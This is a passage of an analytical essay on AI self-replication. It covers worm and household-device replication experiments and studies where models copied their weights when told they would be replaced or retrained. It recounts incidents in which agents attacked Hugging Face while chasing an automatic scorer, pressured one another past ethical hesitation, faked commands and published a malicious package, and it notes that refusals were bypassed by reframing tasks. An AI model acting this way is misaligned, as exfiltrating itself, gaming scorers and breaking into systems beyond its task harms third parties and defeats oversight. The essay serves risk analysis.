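An agent that can try many targets does not need a high success rate on each to spread. In June 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* reported tests of this on an isolated virtual network with a *worm* (a program that spreads from computer to computer without human help). The worm used a language model small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

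*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes 15 seven-day experiments with the worm on a network of 33 deliberately vulnerable machines. On average, the worm gained a high level of control over 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. Some lines of descent reached seven generations.

The worm copied itself to nearly nine-tenths of the machines it had taken over. Individual attacks often failed, but other copies kept returning to the same machines until one succeeded. If each attack has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one in 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. Repeated attacks would be riskier on a network that people were watching, because each failure would give them another chance to notice the worm.

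### Cheap household devices

Replicators that need data-centre processors can run on few computers. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, considered much cheaper hosts. They wrote on 12 October that small models "may be months away from being capable enough to self-replicate" on devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. They based this on several experiments, but no small model replicated itself from start to finish in any of them.

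In the first, a model with 9 billion weights tried to get a language model running on nine types of hardware, and succeeded on eight. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* lists Apple computers, small circuit boards and a PC with a gaming graphics card among them. Opus 4 had mostly failed at this step in Air and colleagues' tests, which used a single type of machine. Here too, the model installed a different model instead of a copy of itself. According to Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Qwen model installed a version of Llama.

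The small model also benefited from its predecessors' experience. Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech article on the study, reports that the model set up the software 45 per cent of the time on its own, and between 61 and 84 per cent of the time when each generation passed its notes to the next. Exact copies of a model's weights do not evolve, but notes can differ between lines of copies, and here they affected success. The copies inherited a useful variation, much as Dalek's offspring inherit components that their parent wrote, though Zhou and Freeman did not let different sets of notes compete.

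Another experiment tested whether the hardware could run a useful model. Zhou and Freeman divided a 26-billion-weight model among 15 TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, the model would take an estimated 71 to 150 hours to write the roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens needed to set up the software on a new device. The 9-billion-weight model would need 28 to 51 hours. Zhou and Freeman therefore expect the number of copies to double over days, whereas an ordinary worm can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes.

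The complete cycle succeeded only in what Zhou and Freeman call simplified evaluations, which used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices and required no login. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion weights, directed the spread, which reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. GLM-5.2 was far too large to run on any of the devices, so it stayed on a separate server throughout and installed a Llama model with 8 billion weights instead. No other open-weight model in the test completed the cycle without GLM-5.2's help.

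The only models that could do the whole job were too large to fit on the devices. Zhou and Freeman expect this to change. They write that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and small replicators "may be possible soon after". The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters story, turned this into a warning that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year. The original claim is weaker, because matching GLM-5.2 would mean succeeding on eight unlocked imitation devices.

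Even the weaker claim depends on an extrapolation that Zhou and Freeman call rough. They measured progress with a general index of AI ability, and a small model could catch up on that index and still make mistakes in a long sequence of steps. The small model would also have to direct the work at the speed of a TV box, which GLM-5.2 did not have to do.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports an objection from Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that the set-up had been engineered to succeed. He is right about self-replication, since GLM-5.2 never copied itself. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quotes Zhou and Freeman as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Kurtzer is also right that entering a system left open is not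 much of a hack. His claim that the model showed no agency is less convincing, at least in the engineer's sense of the word, because the model chose and carried out the steps.

In a more decisive test, a small model would run on the same kind of device as its target, transfer its own weights to that target, and leave a copy there that went on to do the same.

The table compares what the main tests covered.

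| Test | Computing power | Weights | Working copy | Keeping it running | Copy repeats the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying on one computer (2024) | Supplied | Supplied | Tested | Not scored | Tried, but success rate unclear |
| RepliBench (2025) | Tested separately | Tested separately | Tested separately | Tested separately | Tested separately |
| Weak servers (May 2026) | Tested on a named target | Supplied; Qwen agents copied their own, Claude and GPT agents copied Qwen's | Tested | Not scored | Tested for Qwen only |
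| Network of 33 machines (June 2026) | Tested | Not scored separately | Tested | Not scored separately | Up to seven generations |
| Imitation household devices (October 2026) | Tested, with no login needed | Those of a smaller model | Tested | Not scored | The directing model stayed on its own server |

Researchers know least about whether agents can keep their copies running. In most of these tests, a copy counts as a success if it answers one question, even if it disappears when the computer's owner restarts the machine.

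### Weak defences and conspicuous copies

Real companies protect their servers with firewalls, limits on repeated requests and software that looks for intruders. Air and colleagues used none of these, and each of their targets had a single weakness that was easy to exploit. They acknowledge this, but reply that other researchers are already measuring how well AI breaks into computers, and that they wanted to test the copying that follows. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but the 81 per cent figure does not measure the chance that Claude could install a model on an ordinary company's server.

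The objection applies less to household devices than to a bank's computers, because a TV box with no password is a fairly realistic model of some real TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman still describe their result as an upper bound on real-world success, since they left every device open.

A second practical objection is that language models are very large, which makes them hard to copy secretly. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes. Sending them takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, a speed common in data centres, and about 13 hours at 20 megabits per second, which is more typical of home uploads. The copy then keeps an expensive processor busy, and the processor's owner may notice this on the electricity meter or the bill.

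Air and colleagues give several reasons why defenders might still miss the copying. The agents moved the files in different ways from run to run and set up each copy differently, so there was no fixed pattern to search for. Companies that work with AI routinely move files of this size. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median company takes 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant.

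That last comparison is not quite fair, because the 10-day figure covers intrusions of all kinds, including many by people who tried to avoid notice. An intruder who moves 119 gigabytes and occupies a processor around the clock may be much easier to find. The point about ordinary traffic is stronger, but it applies only where people already run large models, and nobody normally runs one on a TV box. Tom's Hardware argues that sending weights to such devices, and then passing messages among the boxes that share a model, would create enough traffic to be very easy to detect. However, someone would have to be monitoring the connection, and few people do that for their television.

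### Copying when nobody asked

Most of these agents copied a model because they were told to. In its report on Pan and colleagues' experiment, BGR remarked that nobody should be surprised that an AI can follow instructions.

This objection doesn't apply to deliberate misuse, because a criminal who wants a worm will give the instruction. The experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about such misuse than about AI acting on its own. A person also needs to give the instruction only once. In the chain from Canada to India, each agent passed on the prompt with the weights, so the later copies inherited the order to replicate as part of their description.

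The objection does matter to anyone who fears that an agent will start copying itself during an unrelated job. That risk depends on the agent's propensity to copy itself without being asked, which researchers have to measure in tests that don't tell it to. A few have done so.

- Zhang, Yu, Guo and Shao (2025) gave agents access to a Kubernetes cluster, a system that runs programs on many computers and can add more copies of a program when demand rises. They then put the agents under operational pressure, such as heavy traffic or a threat of termination. More than half of the models they tested tried to replicate themselves.
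- Meinke and colleagues (2024) told leading models that they were about to be replaced. Some of the models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server.
- Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When it had an opportunity to copy its weights elsewhere, it did so in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition.

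The first result needs the most careful interpretation because clusters are designed to let software add copies, and an agent that does so to handle heavy traffic may just be doing its job. Copying is a warning sign only when it exceeds what the job requires or helps keep the agent running against its operators' wishes.

In the other two studies, the models faced a threat to their continued existence or to their present values, and had a means of escape readily available. The contrast between 0.5 per cent and 35 per cent or more shows how strongly the situation can matter. It also makes it hard to call the copying "spontaneous". Nobody told the models to copy themselves, but the researchers had built a situation in which copying was an obvious next step. Jacques Loeb would have seen no need to ask whether the models feared anything. He would have wanted to know which conditions set off the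 behaviour, and these experiments identify some of those conditions.

AISI, by contrast, reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as the models became much more capable of it. Air and colleagues cite this finding and accept that present systems may have no lasting motivation to replicate. They expect this could change as companies train agents for longer tasks, because an agent is more likely to finish its task if it keeps running. This prediction is theoretical, and the AISI result does not support it so far.

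The AISI result also does not rule out that agents try to copy themselves on rare occasions. If an agent tried in one job out of 100,000, a laboratory that ran 1,000 tests would have about a 99 per cent chance of seeing no attempts, while a company's agents doing ten million jobs a year would make about a hundred.

A model that can replicate may still refuse an order to do so, but refusals turned out to be an unreliable safeguard. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62 per cent of runs against Air and colleagues' first target, in none against the second, and in 78 per cent against the third, although its weights were the same throughout. Describing the task as a security contest or a safety test could be enough to get past a refusal, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can train the refusals away.

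The tests of propensity made copying easy, and in the tests that made it harder, the agent was told to copy itself. An agent would need both the ability and the inclination to break into a protected server and install itself there while it was supposed to be doing someone's accounts. None of these experiments tested for the two together.

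## Cases recorded outside controlled tests

Researchers who test for copying choose the targets and the instructions, so unstaged events are a useful check on their results. The recorded cases differ greatly, but four questions help to compare them: what spread or changed, who supplied the machines, whether the copies lasted, and whether anyone intended it. Two of the 2026 cases began in company tests but are included because the agents went far beyond what the testers had planned.

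### A worm with no intelligence

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a small program onto the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. The program copied itself from one machine to the next without further help, and within a day or so it had reached perhaps 6,000 of them. (Nobody counted them, and the figure is a rough estimate.)

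The Morris worm copied all of itself, including the part that did the copying, onto computers whose owners had not agreed to it. Its author, Morris, intended it to spread but apparently not to do damage. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy. Morris feared that administrators would fake the sign of a copy to keep the worm out, so he made it copy itself anyway one time in seven. That was far too often, and computers filled up with copies until they were too slow to use.

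Restarting a computer cleared the worm, but other infected machines soon sent it back. The population of worms therefore outlasted its individual copies, until administrators removed it over the next few days. Some later worms lasted much longer. Researchers were still finding Conficker on hundreds of thousands of computers years after it appeared in 2008.

None of these programs could plan or learn, so spreading and surviving on other people's machines doesn't require intelligence. A report that some AI has spread would not by itself show that it was intelligent.

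In *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (1994), Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who had analysed the worm, compared computer viruses with properties that researchers had proposed for living things, such as self-reproduction, a stored description of oneself and a metabolism. He distinguished viruses, which attach themselves to other programs, from worms, which run on their own. Viruses met most of the criteria at least loosely; for example, their use of a computer's electricity might pass for a metabolism. Spafford concluded that viruses come very close to artificial life, but he thought this probably revealed a flaw in the definition. He also doubted that anything could be alive in an otherwise lifeless environment.

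That last doubt would also count against the first organisms on Earth, which must have lived in just such an environment. His suspicion of the definition is better founded. A computer virus can satisfy the listed properties by drawing current from a wall socket, even though it neither makes nor repairs any of its own parts, because the list doesn't require it to.

### A thousand agents on a message board

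In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. It meant each agent to work alone and without the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

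Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but gave them free use of its models. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The main events are well documented, but some of the details may be wrong.

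The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how an automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

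Some habits spread from one agent to another. On 9 July one agent created a mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main board had become crowded. Another mailbox appeared about eight hours after that, and within minutes an agent inspected it and decided to adopt the convention. Other agents copied a way of signing messages to prove who had written them. A later group of agents found the board after 13 July and also adopted the signatures.

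Messages also changed what agents were trying to do. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had judged this to be unauthorized. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and continued, although the sender had no authority to give it. Other agents resisted the pressure. Some wrote that the attack was unethical and left, and OpenAI reports that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

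More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack, but this alone doesn't show that they were persuaded to. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on the same research model, and identical models with similar tasks may reach the same decision separately. The transcripts are better evidence of influence, because some record an agent changing its plans because of a message it had read.

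Work could also outlast the agent that began it. The agent that started the main board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer then coordinated hundreds of other agents. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, describes projects that lasted several agent "lifetimes". Notes also helped later generations in Zhou and Freeman's tests on household devices, but in those tests the researchers had arranged for the notes to be passed on.

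The tendency to communicate may also have passed from one group of agents to the next more slowly, through training. Agents in OpenAI's training runs had been leaving one another notes since May. The company accidentally erased the board holding these notes when it rebuilt the software store in early July, but by 8 July agents had found another way to make one. According to OpenAI's technical report, the research model had trained during the weeks when the old board existed. The company also found that unauthorized communication became more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the model. The tendency to write notes therefore probably remained in the model's weights after the notes were erased, and it is much harder to remove from there.

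### Why this was not self-replication

The number of agents on the board rose from one to about 1,200 in a few days, but the agents did not reproduce. OpenAI had launched them, and they found the board separately. Before the investigation, Cotra thought several of them might have descended from a single agent, but she learned that they were separate runs.

Messages, files and techniques spread from agent to agent, but OpenAI's summary of the incident does not describe any agent copying its weights to another computer. Agents did run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, but agents still running on OpenAI's machines controlled that code.

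The events of 12 July support this. At about 01:30 a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they think an outside process probably ended them. A worm would have begun to replace the lost copies, but the attack on Hugging Face wound down, and the company shut out the remaining agents the next day.

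On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had made and left behind, and used it to regain access to OpenAI's systems. An engineer undoing such an incident therefore has to remove what the agents made as well as the agents.

OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models by 23 July. It then found one more version still running and stopped it on 29 July. OpenAI had started the models itself, on its own computers, but still took six more days to find and stop this one.

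According to OpenAI, no person directed the attack. But the company had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and it ran the tests with reduced safeguards. In later tests, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the harness and standing instructions of its public chatbot. The same weights may therefore be much safer with one harness and set of instructions than with another.

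Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

### A program that a model wrote

OpenAI's disclosure prompted others to look through their own records. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). It found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs.

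In one case, Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and published it on PyPI, a public library of Python programs. An article reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Anthropic Research Model Reportedly Scanned 9,000 Targets and Compromised Real Company's Application* (2026) says that the package ran on 15 real systems before the library's automatic defences removed it. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* says only that 15 systems downloaded it during the hour it was available. The first account describes a more serious incident, since a system can download a package without running it.

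In both versions, a program that Claude had written spread without Claude's weights. The 15 systems belonged to other people, and the package was public for only an hour. Anthropic did not intend any of this, as it had meant to keep its test environments sealed off from the internet. The case resembles the mother robot that glued cubes together, because in both cases a machine built something unlike itself that could not build another machine.

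In the other two incidents, which put models in similar positions, Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognizing that the system was real, while an internal research model stopped once it reached the same conclusion.

Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, rare enough for a small test programme to miss. But the incidents were break-ins and involved no self-copying.

### Personas that travel through people

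Text can also spread when people carry it between chatbots. In September 2025 Adele Lopez described what she took to be examples in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. During long conversations, some chatbots adopted a mystical persona that claimed to have awakened and often talked about spirals. Their users then posted texts online, which Lopez called seeds, that were meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. She traced the pattern mostly to the spring of 2025 and to OpenAI's model GPT-4o.

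If her interpretation is right, one cycle of reproduction runs as follows.

1. A chatbot with the persona helps a user write a seed.
2. The user posts it.
3. A second user pastes it into another chatbot, which takes on the persona.
4. The second chatbot and its user produce a new seed.

The seed is a description in von Neumann's sense, because people copy it as text and a chatbot also follows it as instructions. The host environment provides nearly everything else. AI companies supply the computers and the weights, and people post and paste the seed. Samuel Butler would have counted those people as part of the seed's reproductive system. But chain letters, which are older than computers, also spread by persuading readers to copy them. The new element is that a chatbot can write the letter, adapt it to the reader and answer questions about it.

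Lopez's evidence has a serious selection bias, because she could see only what people chose to post. A chatbot whose persona never encouraged its user to publish anything would not have appeared in her search, so the personas she found were bound to look good at spreading. They may also be rare. If 100 million people used a chatbot and one in 100,000 posted a text of this kind, there would be 1,000 posts, enough to fill a forum, even if none of them affected another chatbot.

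Similarity between the personas also does not show that one descended from another. People using the same model might have brought out the same persona independently, just as agents in the July incident invented mailboxes separately. Many cases appeared suddenly in one season, mostly with one model, and a change in that model would explain this at least as well as spread from person to person. A better test would follow individual seeds, count how many new seeds each one produced, and check whether a peculiar phrase in one reappeared in its descendants. For the persona to keep spreading, each seed would have to produce more than one new seed on average. Lopez's collection shows that people posted seeds, but it does not give that average.

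It is harder to say whether anyone intended the spread. The users posted the seeds deliberately, and many seem to have believed they were helping a conscious being. The chatbot may only have been continuing a style of conversation that the user had encouraged.

People can also keep a model in use without spreading anything. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its chatbot in August 2025, users protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. The model returned because people were attached to it, not because it had copied itself.

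### A social network for agents

In January 2026, the American entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a website where AI agents post messages and people are supposed only to watch. Most of the agents were personal assistants that people ran on computers they owned or rented. They visited the site at regular intervals, read posts and replied. Some posts announced a religion for agents, and others proposed ways to talk without human observers.

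The site soon claimed to have about 1.5 million agents. The security company Wiz examined its database and found only about 17,000 people behind them, or almost 90 agents for each person. Wiz also found that nothing reliably prevented a person from posting as an agent.

In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li used the timing of accounts' posts to look for human involvement in six episodes that had attracted wide attention. An agent left alone tends to post on a regular schedule, and instructions from a person disrupt it. None of the six episodes began with an account that was clearly acting on its own, and three began with accounts whose timing suggested that a person was involved. An irregular schedule can have other causes, but these findings are a good reason not to treat the most dramatic posts as the agents' own ideas.

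Moltbook let agents pass text to one another, and experiments had already shown that an instruction could spread through this kind of channel. But people had started the agents, paid for them, and could switch them off, so a large number of accounts is not evidence that the agents multiplied by themselves.

The July incident is better evidence than Moltbook about agents influencing one another, although it involved far fewer agents. Nobody had built the message board for them, and investigators could read the agents' recorded reasoning, while most observers of Moltbook saw only the posts.

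The table compares the cases.

| Case | What spread or changed | Who supplied the machines | Did it last? | Who intended it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm (1988) | The whole program | Owners who had not agreed | For days, until people removed it | Morris intended the spread but not its speed |
| July message board (2026) | Messages, files, techniques and some goals | OpenAI; its agents also used other organisations' servers | The agents stopped; some of their material remained | No person; agents often knew it was outside their task |
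| Claude's package (2026) | A program that Claude wrote | 15 outside systems | Available for about an hour | Nobody at Anthropic |
| Chatbot personas (2025) | Texts that bring out a persona | AI companies | Unclear | Users posted the texts deliberately |
| Moltbook (2026) | Posts that agents read | The agents' owners | Only while owners ran the agents | Owners signed the agents up |

Only the Morris worm copied itself whole onto other people's machines and kept going, and it contained no AI.

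### No confirmed case by mid-October 2026

By mid-October 2026, there was no confirmed public report of an AI replicating in the wild. Confirming a case would require showing that a model's own weights were running on computers nobody had given it, that the copies kept running and made more, and that no person was helping. Coverage of Zhou and Freeman's study treats such replication as a possibility. Mint's *From smart TVs to ovens* notes that their experiments do not establish that autonomous replication is happening in the real world. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University calls the scenario reasonable to consider after the incidents of the preceding three months, but warns against treating it as a prediction.

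In November 2025 Google described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental malicious program that prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code and tried to copy itself to other drives. It combined copying with variation, which the AI agents in most tests did not. But Gemini ran on Google's servers, so Google could cut off the program's access to it. The company had also seen no sign that the program could break into a real network.

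The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none has occurred, partly because victims often fail to notice intrusions. Anthropic says that the two organisations it had reached had not detected the intrusions on their systems. Developers can also miss activity on their own computers. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the ExploitGym tests but advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. The company did not connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July.

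The records may also be incomplete or misleading. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts in the July investigation, an agent made it look as though it had run a different command. The examples the investigators found were small tests meant to fool the automatic scorer, not people, but better fakes would be harder to find. A victim who found a worm might also be unable to tell whether a model was directing it, or whether a person was directing the model.

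Some organisations that know of an incident have reasons to keep quiet, and investigators can face a related pressure. Wijk and colleagues worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future. They say this affected some decisions about wording and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

Companies also have incentives to publicize such cases. A security company that caught the first self-sustaining AI would become famous, and an AI company may benefit from making its products sound formidable. Geo News quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post. A large outbreak would be hard to miss because so many people are looking for one.

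How much the silence should reassure us depends on how likely a real case would be to become public. Let *p* be the probability we gave to such a replicator before looking at the news, and *q* the chance that it would have been found and confirmed by now. After hearing nothing, the probability should be

*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*)

Suppose *p* is 10 per cent. For a replicator that had filled thousands of data-centre processors, *q* might be 90 per cent, and the silence would reduce the probability to about 1 per cent. For a few slow copies on neglected machines, *q* might be only 10 per cent, and the probability would hardly change, falling to about 9 per cent. (The numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has measured *q*.)

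## What could happen if copies multiply without human control

A few slow copies on neglected machines would do little harm if they stayed few. Their number would grow if they made new copies faster than people removed them.

### Growth and removal

Suppose a population of copies doubles every three days when nobody interferes. Zhou and Freeman expected doubling to take days on household devices, so three days is a reasonable figure to try. The population's growth rate, *r*, is then ln 2 / 3, or 0.231 a day. One copy becomes about a thousand in 30 days and about a million in 60.

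If people remove copies at a rate *m*, a population that starts with *N*₀ copies will have, after *t* days,

*N* = *N*₀ e^((*r* − *m*)*t*)

so it grows only while *r* is larger than *m*. Removing 20 per cent a day leaves a growth rate of 0.031, and doubling then takes about 22 days. One copy now needs more than seven months to become a thousand. Removing 25 per cent a day makes the population shrink by half about every 37 days. (These are continuous rates, like continuously compounded interest. A rate of 20 per cent removes about 18 per cent of the copies that were running at the start of the day.)

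A little extra effort can therefore turn growth into decline, but the decline may be slow. At 25 per cent a day, 10,000 copies would take about 16 months to fall to one, and if the defenders lost interest before then, the remaining copies would start multiplying again.

The formula also assumes that the copies never run out of computers. If only *K* machines are suitable and copies find them by chance, growth slows as the machines fill up, and the population settles at

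*K*(1 − *m*/*r*)

With 10,000 suitable machines and 20 per cent removal, the population would level off at about 1,340 copies. Defenders can also secure machines before any copy reaches them. Securing 14 per cent of the machines would reduce *r* from 0.231 to 0.199, just below the removal rate, and the population would slowly die out.

The supply of chips limits how many copies can run, because software cannot make chips. Copies also need electricity. If each one kept a one-kilowatt processor busy, a million copies would use a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Bandwidth is less of an obstacle, since even a home connection can upload a large model's weights in under a day, but the traffic may reveal the copies. Copies that rented their computers would need money, and their payments would leave records. If rent cost $50 a day and each new rental required a $150 deposit,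 a copy would have to earn $100 a day to cover its own rent and start another copy every three days.

Hintze sees the size of current large models as the main safeguard for now. Storing and running one takes so much computing that he expects covert spread to be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. The removal rate would probably also rise as the number of copies grew, since thousands attract more attention than ten.

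The philosopher Maarten Boudry considers computer viruses and worms a long natural experiment in self-spreading software. He points out that they have circulated since the 1980s, with billions of machines to attack, and have not taken over the internet. This is good evidence that defenders can hold back replicators that change only in simple ways. It is weaker evidence about an AI agent that could read how defenders caught similar agents and write code to evade them, although the defenders would have AI too.

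### Evolution with and without a breeder

The arithmetic treats all copies as alike. In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry asked what would happen if they varied. Eörs Szathmáry had previously distinguished living systems from units of evolution. The three researchers call AI evolvable when its components, its ways of learning and the conditions in which people deploy it can undergo Darwinian evolution.

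Müller and colleagues describe two ways copies could multiply. In the *breeder* scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, as they do in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In the *ecosystem* scenario, nobody sets a goal, and the variants that spread best become common, as in Tierra. The researchers expect the ecosystem scenario to produce cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, because these have evolved even among very simple programs.

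They also doubt that breeders would stay in control. Breeding cows for more milk doesn't make them better at escaping from the farm, but AI developers select for cognitive ability. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that this will make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping from them.

Removing copies can make matters worse if they vary. Imagine a million copies, of which 100 have an inherited difference that hides them from a security scan. Each scan removes 99 per cent of the rest. Hidden copies make up about 1 per cent of the survivors after one scan, half after two and 99 per cent after three. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way. If all the copies had been alike, and the scan had missed some only by chance, about one would have survived the third scan, and a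 fourth would probably have removed it. (The example ignores copies made between scans and assumes that nobody improves the scan.)

None of this requires great intelligence. The rabies virus changes the behaviour of far more intelligent mammals in ways that help it spread. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports another of the paper's examples, the ancient bacteria that began releasing oxygen and made much of the Earth uninhabitable for earlier organisms.

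### How fast it could go

Biological evolution has to wait for useful mutations, but bacteria can speed this up by picking up genes from unrelated bacteria, including genes for antibiotic resistance. This is called *horizontal gene transfer*. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), Müller and colleagues think a language model could do something similar with software by working out what it needs to survive and replicate, finding code that does it, and adding that code to itself. Xie's Dalek has done part of this on a small scale, though only for a task that a person had set.

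Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares the speed of three kinds of evolution in a mathematical model. In Darwinian evolution, each individual keeps the behaviour it inherited, so after the environment changes, the population adapts only as well-suited individuals multiply. This can take arbitrarily long if they are rare at first. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they learned. In what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, each individual produces several variants of itself, tests them and keeps the best. If learning is effective enough, populations adapt fastest under agent-directed evolution and slowest under Darwinian evolution.

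Testing more variants always helps in the model, but with diminishing returns. In the most favourable case, the gain in speed from testing *n* variants grows roughly as 2 log *n*, so going from 10 variants to 100 doubles the gain, while going from 100 to 1,000 increases it by only half. On hard problems, the gain approaches a fixed limit. These results are theorems about a simple model with two possible actions, so they support the ranking but can't be used to estimate how many months a real system would need.

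Müller and colleagues' largest claim is that evolvable AI could bring about a *major transition in evolution*. Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith used this term for rare changes in how living things store information or in what counts as an individual, such as the step from RNA to DNA or from single cells to many-celled bodies. Müller and colleagues see early signs of such a change in the growing complexity of AI, in new ways of combining parts of models, and in teams of agents that work as a unit. Open Forum replies that similar things happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution and are not yet evidence of a major transition. The paper is fairly cautious and, as The Brighter Side of News notes, acknowledges that people still maintain AI systems and limit open-ended evolution by controlling deployment.

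### Would selection make AI selfish?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, and that a selfish species usually has an advantage over one that sacrifices itself for others. AI agents that pursued their own interests with little regard for people might therefore outlast agents that did not. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, defines selfish traits as those that expand AI's influence at the expense of humans. By that definition, an AI can be selfish without wanting anything, for example by helping people build a more intelligent successor that they understand less well.

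Suppose two companies sell bookkeeping agents. One agent stops to ask the customer whenever it is unsure, and the other continues without asking. Busy customers buy the one that doesn't ask, so its maker has more money to develop the next version, and the other company copies the design. After a few rounds, hardly any agent asks questions, although no customer intended to lose control of their accounts.

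In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich replied that this is closer to domestication than to evolution in the wild. Evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planners direct it. Companies, customers and regulators mostly want AI to be obedient and helpful, so they select against selfishness. In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry defines domestication by human control over reproduction. An animal is domesticated if people decide which animals it mates with, so house cats are only partly domesticated.

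The cats are a good comparison for models whose weights anyone can download. The developer chose the traits of the first version but cannot control what other people do with it. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming, because so many people with different aims copy and alter the models. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that thousands of independent breeders also bred dogs in many different directions. Some users will want an offensive weapon or an addictive companion, but in those cases a person chooses the harmful trait, as tobacco companies did when they designed cigarettes.

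Cigarettes have killed a great many people, so AI that was dangerous in the same way could still do great harm. But Boudry is right that the distinction between bred and wild populations affects what we can do about it. People can change what they breed for, or stop breeding, but they can't simply stop a wild population from reproducing.

Boudry also disputes that greater ability makes a system harder to control. People have selectively improved chess programs for decades, and programs that easily beat every grandmaster are no harder to control than earlier ones. But a chess program can only choose chess moves. Making an agent better at writing software and finding passwords improves some of the skills it would need to escape, even if it is never inclined to use them that way.

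The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training. They add that developers can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour, so their tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that people bred animals successfully for thousands of years without understanding genetics. He thinks language models only appear to deceive, because their survival doesn't depend on whether the deception works. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who observed that in machine learning selection acts on parameters and training methods, "not whole systems facing survival pressures".

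Drexler's observation is correct for most training, but harmful behaviour can become common without survival pressure. At OpenAI, agents' unauthorized communication increased during a training run, though no agent's survival depended on it. Ordinary training can strengthen behaviour that nobody wants, just as a careless breeder can produce a bad-tempered dog.

### Variation and who selects

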